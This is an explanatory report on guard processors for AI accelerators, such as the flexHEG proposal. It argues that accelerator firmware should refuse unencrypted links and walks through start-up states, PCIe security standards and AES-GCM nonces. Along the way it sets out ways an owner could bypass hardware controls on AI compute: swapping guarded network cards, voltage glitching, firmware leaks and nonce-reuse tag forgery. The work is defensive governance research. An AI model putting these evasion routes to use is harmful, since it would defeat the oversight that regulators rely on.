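# AI accelerator firmware that refuses unencrypted links, and why external guard processors depend on it

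## What is a guard processor, and which links does it sit on?

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. A guard processor is a separate security processor that sits on an accelerator's connections to the outside world and checks or limits what the accelerator does. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that companies or states use guard processors to prove how they have used their chips without revealing their models, and that the parties to an agreement use them to block computations the agreement forbids. The proposals focus on accelerators because developers of leading models need many of them (Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs) and because very few companies make them. Guard processors are still a proposal,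 though some early prototypes exist.

### The links of an accelerator

In a training run on H100s, the server's ordinary processor, called the host, fetches each batch of text from storage and sends it to the accelerator over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's processor and its add-in devices. The host also uses PCIe to send instructions specifying which small programs, called kernels, the accelerator should run on which data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the H100's PCIe bandwidth as 128 gigabytes a second. Inside the accelerator's package, model weights and intermediate results move between the arithmetic units and the high-bandwidth memory at about 3 terabytes a second, more than twenty times the PCIe rate.

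The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so they are split across several accelerators, which constantly exchange partial results. Neighbouring Nvidia chips do this over NVLink, a direct link that runs at 900 gigabytes a second on an H100. Other makers have equivalents. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 newer accelerators, NVLink cables connect trays of four accelerators to separate trays of switches, so that every accelerator in the rack can reach every other. Results for more distant machines go through a network interface controller, or network card, which sends them to other servers over optical cable. A current high-end card handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. A second network carries saved copies of the weights to storage and connects the servers to the internet.

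Another link, used by the server board's management controller, carries none of the batch. The controller is a small processor with its own slow network. It monitors things like power draw and lets staff administer the machine remotely. Such controllers can often restart devices and load new firmware onto them, so the link matters for security despite its low bandwidth.

### The flexHEG proposal

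The most developed design for a guard processor is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The concept comes from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It first appeared in a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which set two essential conditions: there must be no workable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, even by expert physical tampering, and the rules must be changeable without new hardware. Its design had four layers: a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies, the inputs it needs for that decision, tamper detection with a self-disabling mechanism, and a power source that keeps the protections running when the device is unplugged.

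Also in August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expanded the memo into an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They preferred to make the guard a separate chip, mainly because outsiders can audit a small open-source processor more easily than a block inside a proprietary accelerator. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad gives a more practical reason: the team wanted to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia processor, and a future accelerator could include the guard on the same chip.

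ARIA then commissioned a series of three reports, all dated April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is an overview. The second is Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options*. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), deals with treaties and other dealings between states. The series calls the guard a "guarantee processor" and covers a wider range of devices than the memo did. In 2024 the scheme required a chip that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. In the 2025 overview this is optional, and a casing that only shows signs of tampering is enough for some uses.

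Petrie and colleagues' interim report works through one example in which guards verify a limit on the size of training runs. Each guard counts the arithmetic operations that its accelerator performs to produce an intermediate result, and attaches the count to the result when it moves to another accelerator. The next guard adds its own count. The counts, traced back to the random numbers from which training began, add up to the total computation behind the finished model. The guards can then certify that the total is below a threshold without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If the parties also want enforcement, a guard can block any step that would push the total over the limit.

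The guard needs physical protection because an owner with a soldering iron could otherwise disconnect it or feed it false signals. The secure enclosure is a casing around the accelerator, its memory and the guard. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and breaking it changes its electrical properties. This triggers a response that wipes the secret keys and may also blow microscopic fuses that the accelerator needs to work. IBM and the company Private Machines already sell small cryptographic devices with the highest certified level of physical protection. An accelerator is harder to enclose because a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the casing. Petrie and Aarne also think a nation-state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

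The August 2024 interim report mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but does not claim it would meet all the security requirements. The memo set a target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described an existing prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption at high resolution. That device measures from outside the accelerator and cannot control its traffic, so it falls short of the design that the stronger claims for flexHEG depend on.

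### The Interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a guard component that sits on the main data path an Interlock. In their design, all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through it, so it can both record and stop the flow. A big advantage is that the guard's designers can treat the accelerator as a black box, without needing trade secrets from Nvidia or anyone else, or having to trust the accelerator's reports about itself. A guard off that path, for example in the plug-in module that manages the server board, would be much easier to install, but an attacker could also feed it false readings more easily.

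The Interlock could be a block on the accelerator's own silicon, a small chip beside it, a part of the memory, or a separate device that works as a relay or switch on the network. The closer it sits to the arithmetic units, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of what encryption alone would cost at each point. They assume about 75 simple operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte, and an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. For NVLink this gives

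900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. The same sum gives about 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for the memory. Dedicated circuits could change these numbers a good deal, but the order of the links would stay the same, and it helps explain why so much of the discussion turns to the network card.

Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network card the most promising version for outside developers. Network cards already sit on the path between servers, many contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and data-centre operators can swap one maker's card for another's. Their model is Amazon's Nitro system, which uses a card of Amazon's own design as a security boundary between customers. They still expect the large cloud companies to resist, because these companies would have to replace their own methods of configuring and encrypting their clusters.

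A guard in the network card covers only the network link, though. The host's instructions reach an H100 over PCIe without passing through the card, and NVLink traffic between accelerators also bypasses it. The card can read the accelerator's memory directly over PCIe, but those reads may pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake them.

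A larger enclosure solves part of this. If it surrounds the host and all the accelerators that share NVLink, most traffic crossing the boundary has to go through the card, and the designers still have to secure the storage and management connections. On an NVL72, the enclosure would have to surround the whole rack. Ideally, nobody would open a secure enclosure after it is sealed, but accelerators break and need replacing. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A rack-sized enclosure also means that a single successful attack exposes all 72 accelerators.

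Some related proposals place the monitoring further from the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper from Oxford, distinguishes on-chip mechanisms and tamper-proof accelerator enclosures from network-level methods. One such method is the network tap, a device that intercepts traffic between accelerators and their users or between servers. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, requires taps to intercept all or almost all of the communication. Like a tap, the Interlock monitors only the links it sits on, so traffic can bypass it over any other working link.

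### Keys, signatures and firmware

Suppose two accelerators in different racks each have a guard, and the first must send the second a block of training results. Encryption scrambles the block so that only a holder of the right key can read it, and anyone who taps the cable records what looks like noise. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent the block and whether anyone has changed it. The sending guard uses the key to compute a short tag from the data and sends it with the block. If the owner alters even one digit in transit, say to reduce the count of operations, the tag no longer matches and the second guard discards the block. A common method called AES-GCM provides both encryption and authentication, and Petrie and Aarne assume it in their estimates. A link with neither protection is called a plaintext link.

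Both guards need the same key for this, but they cannot send it unencrypted over the cable. Each guard therefore also has a permanent pair of keys, a public key that anybody may know and a private key that never leaves the device. Only the private key can decrypt data encrypted with the public key. In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the operator starts by declaring which devices will exchange data. The first guard then generates a random session key for this one job, encrypts a copy with each approved recipient's public key, and sends the copies to those recipients. From then on the guards use the session key, because encryption with a shared key is much faster than public-key encryption. A device that is not on the list never gets a session key, so it cannot read the data. The procedure also gives the guards information about which accelerators are working together, which may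 matter more to an inspector than the secrecy of the data.

The sketch has a known flaw because each sender, to save effort, uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can therefore forge messages from every sender whose key that recipient holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could also periodically sign a running summary of their traffic.

A digital signature uses the key pair the other way round, with the private key producing the signature and the public key checking it. A guard could sign a statement that training a particular model took less than a given amount of computation, and a remote regulator could confirm that the statement came from that guard without seeing the model.

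Firmware is the low-level code that runs on controllers inside a chip or on its board. On recent Nvidia GPUs, a small internal controller called the GPU System Processor handles communication with the host's driver software and can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Manufacturers sign their firmware so that a device can reject code from anyone else. This makes an accelerator's firmware an obvious place for rules about its links. Encryption on those links is no longer unusual. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic, and VentureBeat describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as encrypting the entire NVLink fabric.

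### The owner as adversary

A guard processor has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner, whereas computer security usually protects the owner from someone else. The owner keeps the machine in a locked building, employs the staff who maintain it, and may want the guard gone. Davidad wants limits on what the hardware may compute to hold whatever the owner tries, even with secret help from foreign governments, and wants a chip to become useless if someone cuts it open. The guard must also never become a tool for covert spying on the owner's data, no matter what later firmware updates contain.

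Petrie and Aarne classify owners by how much they have to hide. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, and they put companies under domestic regulation in this group. Such a company has whistleblowers to fear, so it would confine the cheating to a few trusted employees, although they note that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's deception over emissions tests. If inspectors visit at random, the company could tamper only with as many devices as it can plausibly report lost. A state that lets others verify its compliance with a treaty is also a covert adversary, because a state that meant to break the treaty openly would have no use for verification. But it might assign hundreds of specialists to the cheating, and it may have helped to design the guard, with the chance to plant a subtle flaw.

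An overt adversary, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty, can set thousands of engineers to work on its own accelerators without worrying about inspectors. If they find a flaw in the guard's logic, they may be able to exploit it across the whole fleet. A casing that shows signs of tampering can be enough against a covert owner if someone inspects it, but it is nearly useless against an overt one. In that case, the device has to disable itself before the owner can disable the guard.

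Petrie and Aarne do not ask for perfect security in either case. They want cheating not to be worthwhile for most actors most of the time. A thief may need to break into only one accelerator to steal a model's weights, but an owner who wants to escape a limit on large training runs may have to bypass the controls on thousands. A method that takes a laboratory and a week per chip is therefore not much of a threat to such a limit, but one that takes only a technician and a screwdriver is. Replacing a guarded network card with an ordinary one looks a lot like the second kind, unless the enclosure stops the technician or the accelerator's own firmware refuses to exchange working data over a plaintext link.

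## Why must the accelerator itself refuse unencrypted traffic?

A technician who swaps a guarded network card for an ordinary one does not have to defeat the guard. The guard can lie on a shelf in perfect working order while the accelerator runs without it. The argument for building a refusal into the accelerator starts from this fact:

1. A guard processor controls only the traffic that passes through it. It can hold back a batch of data or an instruction, but it has no power over an accelerator at the other end of an unplugged cable.
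2. An accelerator that accepts plaintext needs nothing from the guard. Any host that can send ordinary PCIe commands can put it to work.
3. An owner who connects such an accelerator by a route that avoids the guard therefore has an unrestricted accelerator.
4. So either a physical barrier has to stop the owner from making that connection, or the accelerator has to refuse to work over it.

The refusal in step 4 is the encrypted-only rule, under which the accelerator exchanges working data (kernels, training data, weights and results) only over encrypted links, and only with a peer that has proved its identity and is on an approved list.

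The flexHEG literature comes closest to this argument in a caveat in the interim report by Petrie and colleagues. They preferred a separate guard chip, but warned that tampering or interception in the supply chain could then yield unrestricted accelerators. A footnote makes an exception for an accelerator that is cryptographically paired with a particular guard and cannot operate without it. They list how to pair two separate chips securely as an open question. They also suggest that a guard could enforce rules by throttling the accelerator's power, but the same argument applies because the owner can connect another power supply.

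A physical enclosure cannot protect accelerators that are diverted before the guards and enclosures are fitted. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for guards added after manufacture, and note that a guard on the accelerator's own silicon would make diversion harder. If the guard is separate, only the accelerator's own behaviour can protect a diverted chip, so the accelerator must leave the factory already refusing all traffic. If it began refusing traffic only after being paired with a guard, it would still work for whoever diverted it.

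### Four policies for an accelerator

The table below shows whether an owner can run work that the guard would have blocked. "Guard present" means the guard sits on every link that carries working data and holds the keys for it. "Guard removed" means the owner has connected ordinary equipment that sends only plaintext. In the last column, the owner has connected their own device that can also encrypt, which might be just a standard server with modified driver software.

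| The accelerator accepts | Guard present | Guard removed | Owner's own device in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext only | Guard blocks the work | Work runs | Work runs |
| Plaintext and encrypted links | Guard blocks the work | Work runs | Work runs |
| Encrypted links with any peer | Guard blocks the work | Accelerator refuses | Work runs |
| Encrypted links with an approved guard only | Guard blocks the work | Accelerator refuses | Accelerator refuses |

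Supporting encryption doesn't help if the accelerator still accepts plaintext. Requiring encryption but accepting any peer stops only an owner who hasn't written the software to encrypt the link. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a link, but the owner can be one of the two endpoints, using newly generated keys that work as well as anyone else's. Only the last policy denies forbidden work in all three situations, because the accelerator checks who the peer is. The peer must prove that it holds a private key the owner cannot copy.

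A check at start-up would not be enough by itself, because the owner could leave the guard in place during the check, then cut the cable and splice in another device. Encrypting and authenticating all later traffic prevents this, because the new device lacks the session key. The check and the encryption therefore have to use the same keys.

"Approved" can mean one particular guard or any genuine guard, and the choice matters if an attacker extracts a guard's private key. With one-to-one pairing, the stolen key works with a single accelerator, but if accelerators accept any genuine guard, it works with all of them until somebody revokes it. However, strict pairing means that a broken guard takes a working accelerator out of service, and an H100 costs around $30,000. Operators will want a way to pair a replacement, and attackers could then target that procedure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms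 for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, lists a closely related problem among its open research questions: how to securely update which chips may join a group, so that operators can replace broken hardware.

The "guard present" column also depends on the guard being an endpoint of the encrypted link. A guard that only listens on the cable cannot read the traffic if two accelerators encrypt it with their own keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, similarly considers network taps useful only when traffic is unencrypted or somebody shares the key. Refusal can also shut out a guard by blocking its access to memory. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocked third-party devices from reading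 an accelerator's memory directly, which is one way a guard might inspect a workload. An encrypted-only rule would therefore make enforcement worse if it left the guard off the approved list or without the access it needs.

### What refusal denies on each link

An H100 receives both its kernels and its data over PCIe, its link to the host, so if it accepts neither from an unapproved peer, it has nothing to compute. This applies equally to one accelerator on a workbench and to 16,000 in a data centre. The H100 also sends traffic for other servers over PCIe to the network card, so refusal on that link covers the network as well.

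It matters that the approved peer on this link is a guard, or at least a host that someone other than the owner can vouch for. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which a malicious host processor feeds unlogged instructions to an otherwise compliant AI chip, and another that mixes compliant chips with chips that lack the monitoring protocol and so exchange data without logging it. One of their remedies is for each compliant chip to request a certificate from each neighbour, signed by the verifying party, showing that the neighbour also runs the protocol. Encryption or occasional challenges could then confirm that the connection still leads to the same neighbour.

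On the link between accelerators, refusal alone denies much less. The host can still feed each chip separately, so the owner can do small experiments or run any model that fits on one accelerator. The owner loses the fast exchange of partial results that a large training run needs. For a sense of scale, a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At an H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, one chip would need

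10²⁶ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 1,600 years. A fleet of 16,000, the number Meta used for Llama 3, would need about five weeks at the same rate. Isolated chips are therefore not much of a worry to a regulator who cares only about the largest training runs.

O'Gara and colleagues propose using encryption to limit how many accelerators can work together. Accelerators would encrypt all the traffic they send to each other, and an authority would ration the decryption keys. The authority could raise or lower the limit for a particular owner. Small users would hardly notice this rule, whereas refusing unencrypted traffic on the host link affects everyone who owns the chip.

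The cap is also easier to get around. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could send the data over PCIe to the host and from there to other accelerators. On an H100, that route has about a seventh of NVLink's bandwidth, so training would slow down but might not stop. They suggest that designers could add delay to PCIe as a deterrent, which would also slow legitimate traffic but may be acceptable for a chip built to train models.

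The more serious problem is that an owner may need to compromise only a few devices. In data-parallel training, several groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model, train it on different data and periodically average their corrections to the weights. Two groups that each respect the cap could train one model together if a handful of compromised devices carried the averaged corrections between them. By contrast, if the guards would block a workload outright, an owner who wants to run it on 10,000 chips has to bypass the refusal on every chip's host link. Better decentralised training methods would weaken the cap further, because they let distant groups cooperate over slower connections.

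A refusal on the management link would deny no computation, but an owner could use that link to load firmware without the encrypted-only rule.

### Is the firmware the real enforcement point?

A guard can, at least on paper, protect an accelerator without relying on its firmware to refuse plaintext. Petrie and Aarne's Interlock is designed to be the only device that can reach the chip, so even an accelerator that accepts plaintext from anyone would be safe behind it.

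This holds only while the Interlock is, in Petrie and Aarne's words, "the only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator", which the secure enclosure has to ensure. If an owner gets through the enclosure without triggering a response, the Interlock's independence from the accelerator doesn't help, because the accelerator doesn't depend on the Interlock either. Petrie and Aarne concede that retrofitted hardware may be easier to decouple than hardware built into the chip, and they again rely on the enclosure to prevent this. The design therefore doesn't require trust in the accelerator, but it does require trust in the enclosure.

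A regulator who relies on the enclosure has to trust its walls and sensors against whatever tools the owner can bring, and trust the plant that seals each accelerator inside. The regulator also needs some assurance that no data gets in or out by another route. Baker and colleagues note that network taps require limits on such side channels, and suggest inspections, cameras and physical barriers. Against an overt adversary, the hardware must also be able to disable itself. Petrie and Aarne describe large capacitors that could be added to an existing design and would discharge into the chip to destroy it. Microscopic one-time switches spread through the silicon might be more reliable, but the accelerator's maker would have to build them in.

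A regulator who relies on the accelerator's refusal can tolerate someone opening the enclosure, but has to trust the accelerator's maker: its circuits, its firmware and its control of the keys that sign the firmware. Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about this, citing several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got around the hardware security of leading companies. They add that makers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side might distrust the designer from the start. Baker and colleagues think separate devices avoid the worst of these problems, but admit that dedicated security hardware also has a poor record.

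Even if a regulator trusts the accelerator's firmware to turn away unapproved peers, a separate guard is still useful for enforcing the other rules. Refusing unapproved peers is a small and fairly fixed task, whereas counting the operations behind a model or recognising a forbidden kind of training is complicated, and the rules will change. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have exploitable flaws, especially where they are complex or dynamic. Outsiders can also audit the guard more easily than the firmware. With the work divided this way, the regulator has to trust the accelerator's maker for only one narrow behaviour. Even this limited trust fits poorly with flexHEG's aim of working with accelerators that nobody has to trust.

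There are also other ways besides refusing plaintext to make an accelerator useless without its guard. Petrie and Aarne consider deriving a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure's wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. The accelerator's firmware could then be made unreadable without that key. But they see a weakness in this approach, because an attacker needs only one readable copy of the firmware to unlock every device, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Checking for a guard's private key avoids this weakness if each guard has a different key.

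Other proposals require the accelerator to keep receiving signed, expiring licences in order to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of redundant and varied security blocks through the chip to make circumvention harder. This would take considerable work from the accelerator's designers, and new hardware takes years to make and even longer to replace what is already in use. The bypass argument therefore supports putting some kind of lock inside the accelerator wherever the enclosure cannot be relied on. Refusing plaintext best suits a guard on the links, because the accelerator then needs the guard for every message.

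### Using both

The best reason to combine the enclosure with the refusal is that they fail in different ways. The owner has to physically open each enclosure, whereas a firmware flaw may be hard to find but, once found, could work on every accelerator of that model. With both protections in place, an owner who finds a firmware flaw gains little without also opening the enclosure, because the guard is still the only route in. If the owner only opens the enclosure, the accelerator refuses to work. O'Gara and colleagues recommend layering protections in general, since an attacker has to get past every layer.

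The enclosure and the accelerator's refusal are not fully independent protections. An attacker who has opened the enclosure can reach the chip's power supply, and Petrie and Aarne describe how a precisely timed voltage disturbance can make an unprotected device accept firmware with an invalid signature. Designers can counter this by repeating the important checks and comparing the results. If they don't, opening the enclosure also makes the refusal easier to defeat. The refusal adds the most protection when several accelerators share an enclosure, because an attacker who opened it would still have to attack each chip separately. Petrie and colleagues' overview allows for this arrangement, with a single guard managing several accelerators.

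Neither protection covers accelerators sold without it. A compliant accelerator can refuse to work with an older one, but a cluster of only older ones is unaffected. Petrie and Aarne estimate that guards integrated into the hardware would displace unguarded accelerators from frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A firmware rule could arrive sooner if the installed chips already have the necessary encryption circuits, but an owner who wants to keep plaintext links has good reason not to install the update.

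### When evidence of a bypass is enough

Some uses of guards need much less than this. Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional, and a company might want a guard only to prove to a regulator how it has used its accelerators. If the company removes the guard, the accelerator still runs, but without a signed record of what it did. The company can hide some of its computation this way, at the risk that someone notices the gap, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

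A casing that shows signs of tampering is enough for this purpose, and the accelerator can go on accepting plaintext. Random inspection makes a large bypass hard to hide. Suppose an owner has opened 1,000 of 16,000 enclosures and inspectors examine 50 at random. If every opened enclosure shows it, the inspectors will find at least one with a probability of

1 − (15/16)⁵⁰ ≈ 96%.

External power sensors could narrow the gap further. Baker and colleagues propose using them to compare the chips' power consumption with the work the owner has declared. An accelerator working without its guard would use power that didn't correspond to any recorded work.

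This approach can detect tampering too late. A fleet of 16,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak rate would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months, so a quarterly inspection might find the broken seals just as the model is finished. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a precaution against data theft, that each accelerator could regularly send a signal that all is well, with an investigation whenever one goes missing. That signal would also shorten the delay in detecting broken seals. Prompt detection may be enough to deter an adversary that wants to stay hidden. But an adversary willing to act openly can ignore the inspectors, and its accelerators will keep working over plaintext links unless the enclosure disables them or their own firmware refuses unencrypted traffic.

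## What would an accelerator that refuses unencrypted links have to do?

An accelerator cannot reject every unencrypted packet, because two devices have to exchange some unencrypted messages before they share a key. The encrypted-only rule therefore has to specify what the accelerator accepts at each stage between power-on and normal operation, and what it does when something fails. Engineers usually write such rules as a state machine, which lists the states a device can be in and the events that move it between them.

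### The states

Most of the state machine below comes from PCIe security standards, as summarised in Intel's guide for device makers (2023). The step of clearing the memory before the host link comes back is from an experimental Graphcore chip. This report adds the requirement for an approved guard and the rule that the accelerator refuses anything the middle column doesn't list. The accelerator's arithmetic units run only while the link is open.

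| State | What the accelerator accepts | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Nothing | The accelerator has erased its session keys and cleared its memory |
| Restricted start-up | Signed firmware, status queries, key-exchange messages | The peer has proved that it holds an approved guard's private key |
| Peer authenticated | Control messages from that guard | Both sides have loaded matching keys for each direction |
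| Keys loaded | Control messages from that guard | The accelerator has locked its settings, and the guard has checked them and sent a start command |
| Link open | Working data from the guard with a valid tag, in the expected order | Any failure, or a stop command from the guard |
| Link closed | Nothing but a reset | A reset |

"Keys loaded" and "link open" are separate because the two ends never become ready at the same moment. The PCIe standard gives a port up to 10 milliseconds after the start signal to get ready for encrypted packets. The accelerator also has to lock its settings before the guard checks them. Otherwise the owner could pass the check and then change, for example, which memory addresses the host can reach.

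### The start-up window

Restricted start-up is the only state in which the accelerator takes input from a peer it has not authenticated. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and their Blackwell successors contain a security processor that starts from permanent code as soon as the chip has power. Most of the GPU's other firmware comes from the host, so designers can't simply remove restricted start-up. The driver repeatedly reads a status register until the security processor is ready, then sends it a message containing the address in host memory of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key, a signature and the address of a block of start-up settings. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts this firmware, which checks and loads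 the main firmware of the GPU System Processor.

In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, the driver sets up keys for the encrypted session with firmware that is already running on the GPU (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPU therefore has to fetch firmware over PCIe before it can encrypt any PCIe traffic.

For a design like this one, the window has to carry:

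- the routine PCIe messages by which a host finds a device and assigns it addresses;
- reads of a few status registers;
- the start-up message and the firmware it points to;
- the certificates, random challenges and public values of the key exchange;
- basic health readings, such as temperature, on the management link.

Kernels, weights and training data are not on the list, but the accelerator can't enforce that by inspecting the content, because an owner could disguise a kernel as a certificate. It is safer to make such content unusable during start-up by holding the arithmetic units in reset, blocking the host's access to the high-bandwidth memory, and keeping the links to other accelerators off. A kernel that got through would then sit in a small buffer and could not run. The mailbox that PCIe devices use for key-exchange messages is also a poor channel for data, since the standard allows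 a device up to a second to answer each message.

The firmware fetch needs more care because the owner controls the host memory it reads from. The security processor should copy the image into its own memory before checking the signature, so that the owner can't change the image between the check and its use. The Linux documentation describes the start-up settings as separate from the signed firmware image, so designers should assume that the owner can set them to anything and ensure that none of them can weaken the encrypted-only rule. The same documentation describes device options called knobs, including confidential computing mode and the NVLink configuration, which software can change through the security processor without a firmware update. The owner should not be able to turn off the encrypted-only rule with a knob.

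The bigger worry is probably a bug in the code that reads these messages, since it must handle the owner's input before any authentication. Storing the firmware in a memory chip on the accelerator's own board would reduce the unencrypted traffic the accelerator has to accept, because the host would only need to send PCIe housekeeping and key exchange messages. However, the board would need more storage, and operators would need another way to install updates.

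### The standard parts

Three existing standards cover most of the remaining steps on PCIe. A device first uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry group DMTF. The device presents a certificate, signs a random challenge to prove that it holds the matching private key, and reports hashes of its firmware. The two sides then carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same key, which an eavesdropper can't work out. This gives them a protected session for control messages.

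PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the working traffic. Circuits in the port encrypt each packet with keys that arrive through the SPDM session. The third standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), assigns a device, or part of one, to a virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind that cloud customers rent). TDISP locks the device's settings, reports them to the virtual machine and starts the device if the virtual machine accepts them.

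Intel's guide requires the encryption keys and the TDISP commands to be sent in the same SPDM session. If a different session tries to load keys, the device must first erase the old keys and mark the link insecure. This ties the later traffic to the identity check, as the encrypted-only rule requires.

An accelerator maker could build much of the state machine from these parts, but none of the three makes a device refuse a host that doesn't want encryption:

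- **SPDM.** Intel requires the device to prove its identity but only permits it to authenticate the host. The guide gives a practical reason, which is that the host's side of the session may be software, and it is hard to give software a certificate and a private key. A guard processor has a permanent key of its own, so this obstacle disappears.
- **PCIe IDE.** Williams (2025), introducing Linux support for it, describes IDE as a capability in its own right as well as a building block of TDISP, and notes that system software still has to manage its registers. The Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Trusted Execution Environment Security Manager (TSM)* lists one function that enables an encrypted stream and another that disables it. The host's software therefore decides. A stream is insecure until that software has set it up, as Cadence, a maker of chip-design tools, explains.
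- **TDISP.** Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, calls it an optional extension of PCIe. A device starts in an unlocked state, in which the standard lets it exchange plaintext with an ordinary virtual machine.

A host that never requests encryption can still use a fully compliant device normally. AMD describes TDISP as requiring devices to isolate a customer's data from the host's software. Optional encryption works for confidential computing because, if the cloud company turns it off, the customer's virtual machine rejects the device and sends it no data. With a guard processor, the owner and the customer may be the same company. Nobody would then withhold data, so the accelerator itself would have to refuse unencrypted links.

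Two newer standards protect other links. Compute Express Link (CXL) builds on PCIe, lets processors and devices share memory, and has its own version of IDE. UALink connects accelerators to each other, as NVLink does, and its security layer is called UALinkSec. The chip-design company Synopsys sells a CXL encryption module with a bypass mode, which suggests that a chip built with it can also run without encryption. For UALink, Synopsys (2026) offers a module with encryption and "optional authentication". Synopsys doesn't state whether either standard requires a device to encrypt, or which end of the link decides. A maker who wanted an accelerator that accepts only encrypted links would have to disable the bypass permanently and make authentication compulsory.

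### AES-GCM and the nonce

Encryption without authentication fails here because of how AES-GCM, the method behind the Nvidia, Graphcore and PCIe designs, hides a message. AES is a cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key K. GCM doesn't put the message itself through AES. It encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the message as a mask:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N, i + 1)

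Here Pᵢ is the i-th block of the message and Cᵢ is its encrypted form. N is the nonce, a number that the sender may use only once with a given key (many sources call it an initialisation vector, or IV). The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message where the mask has a 1. The receiver computes the same mask and applies it again to recover the message. But flipping a bit of the encrypted packet flips the corresponding bit of the message, so an owner could flip chosen bits of a kernel without knowing the key.

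The tag prevents this. The sender treats the encrypted blocks as coefficients of a polynomial, computes its value at a secret point H derived from the key, and masks the result:

T = G_H(C) ⊕ AES_K(N, 1)

Changing any block changes the value of G, and without H the owner can't work out the new tag.

All of this depends on the nonce never repeating under the same key. If two messages, P and P′, share a nonce, they also share a mask, and the mask cancels out:

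C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

An owner who knows one message can then read the other. The masks on the two tags cancel as well, which leaves an equation that an attacker can use to find H and forge tags. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) calls nonce reuse "catastrophic" for AES-GCM. Forgery is the worse consequence for the encrypted-only rule. The owner submitted the kernels and already knows their contents, but a forged tag could let the owner replace a kernel the guard has approved with one it hasn't.

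The usual defence is to count. Nvidia's GPUs use a 96-bit nonce that changes with every message. There are about 7.9 × 10²⁸ possible values, so even an H100 that filled its 128 gigabytes a second of PCIe bandwidth with 256-byte packets, each with a new nonce, would take

7.9 × 10²⁸ ÷ (5 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds,

or about five trillion years, to use them all. The realistic danger is a counter that starts again. If a device lost its counter in a power cut but kept the key, it would repeat nonces from the first packet. PCIe IDE therefore requires a device to keep its keys and counters together through the lighter power-saving modes, and to destroy the keys on a full reset.

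Counting also prevents replay. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the receiver ignores the nonce sent with a message and uses its own counter, so a recorded message fails the tag check if anyone sends it again. Without this protection, an owner could record an approved job, remove the guard, and rerun the job as often as they liked.

### One packet in each direction

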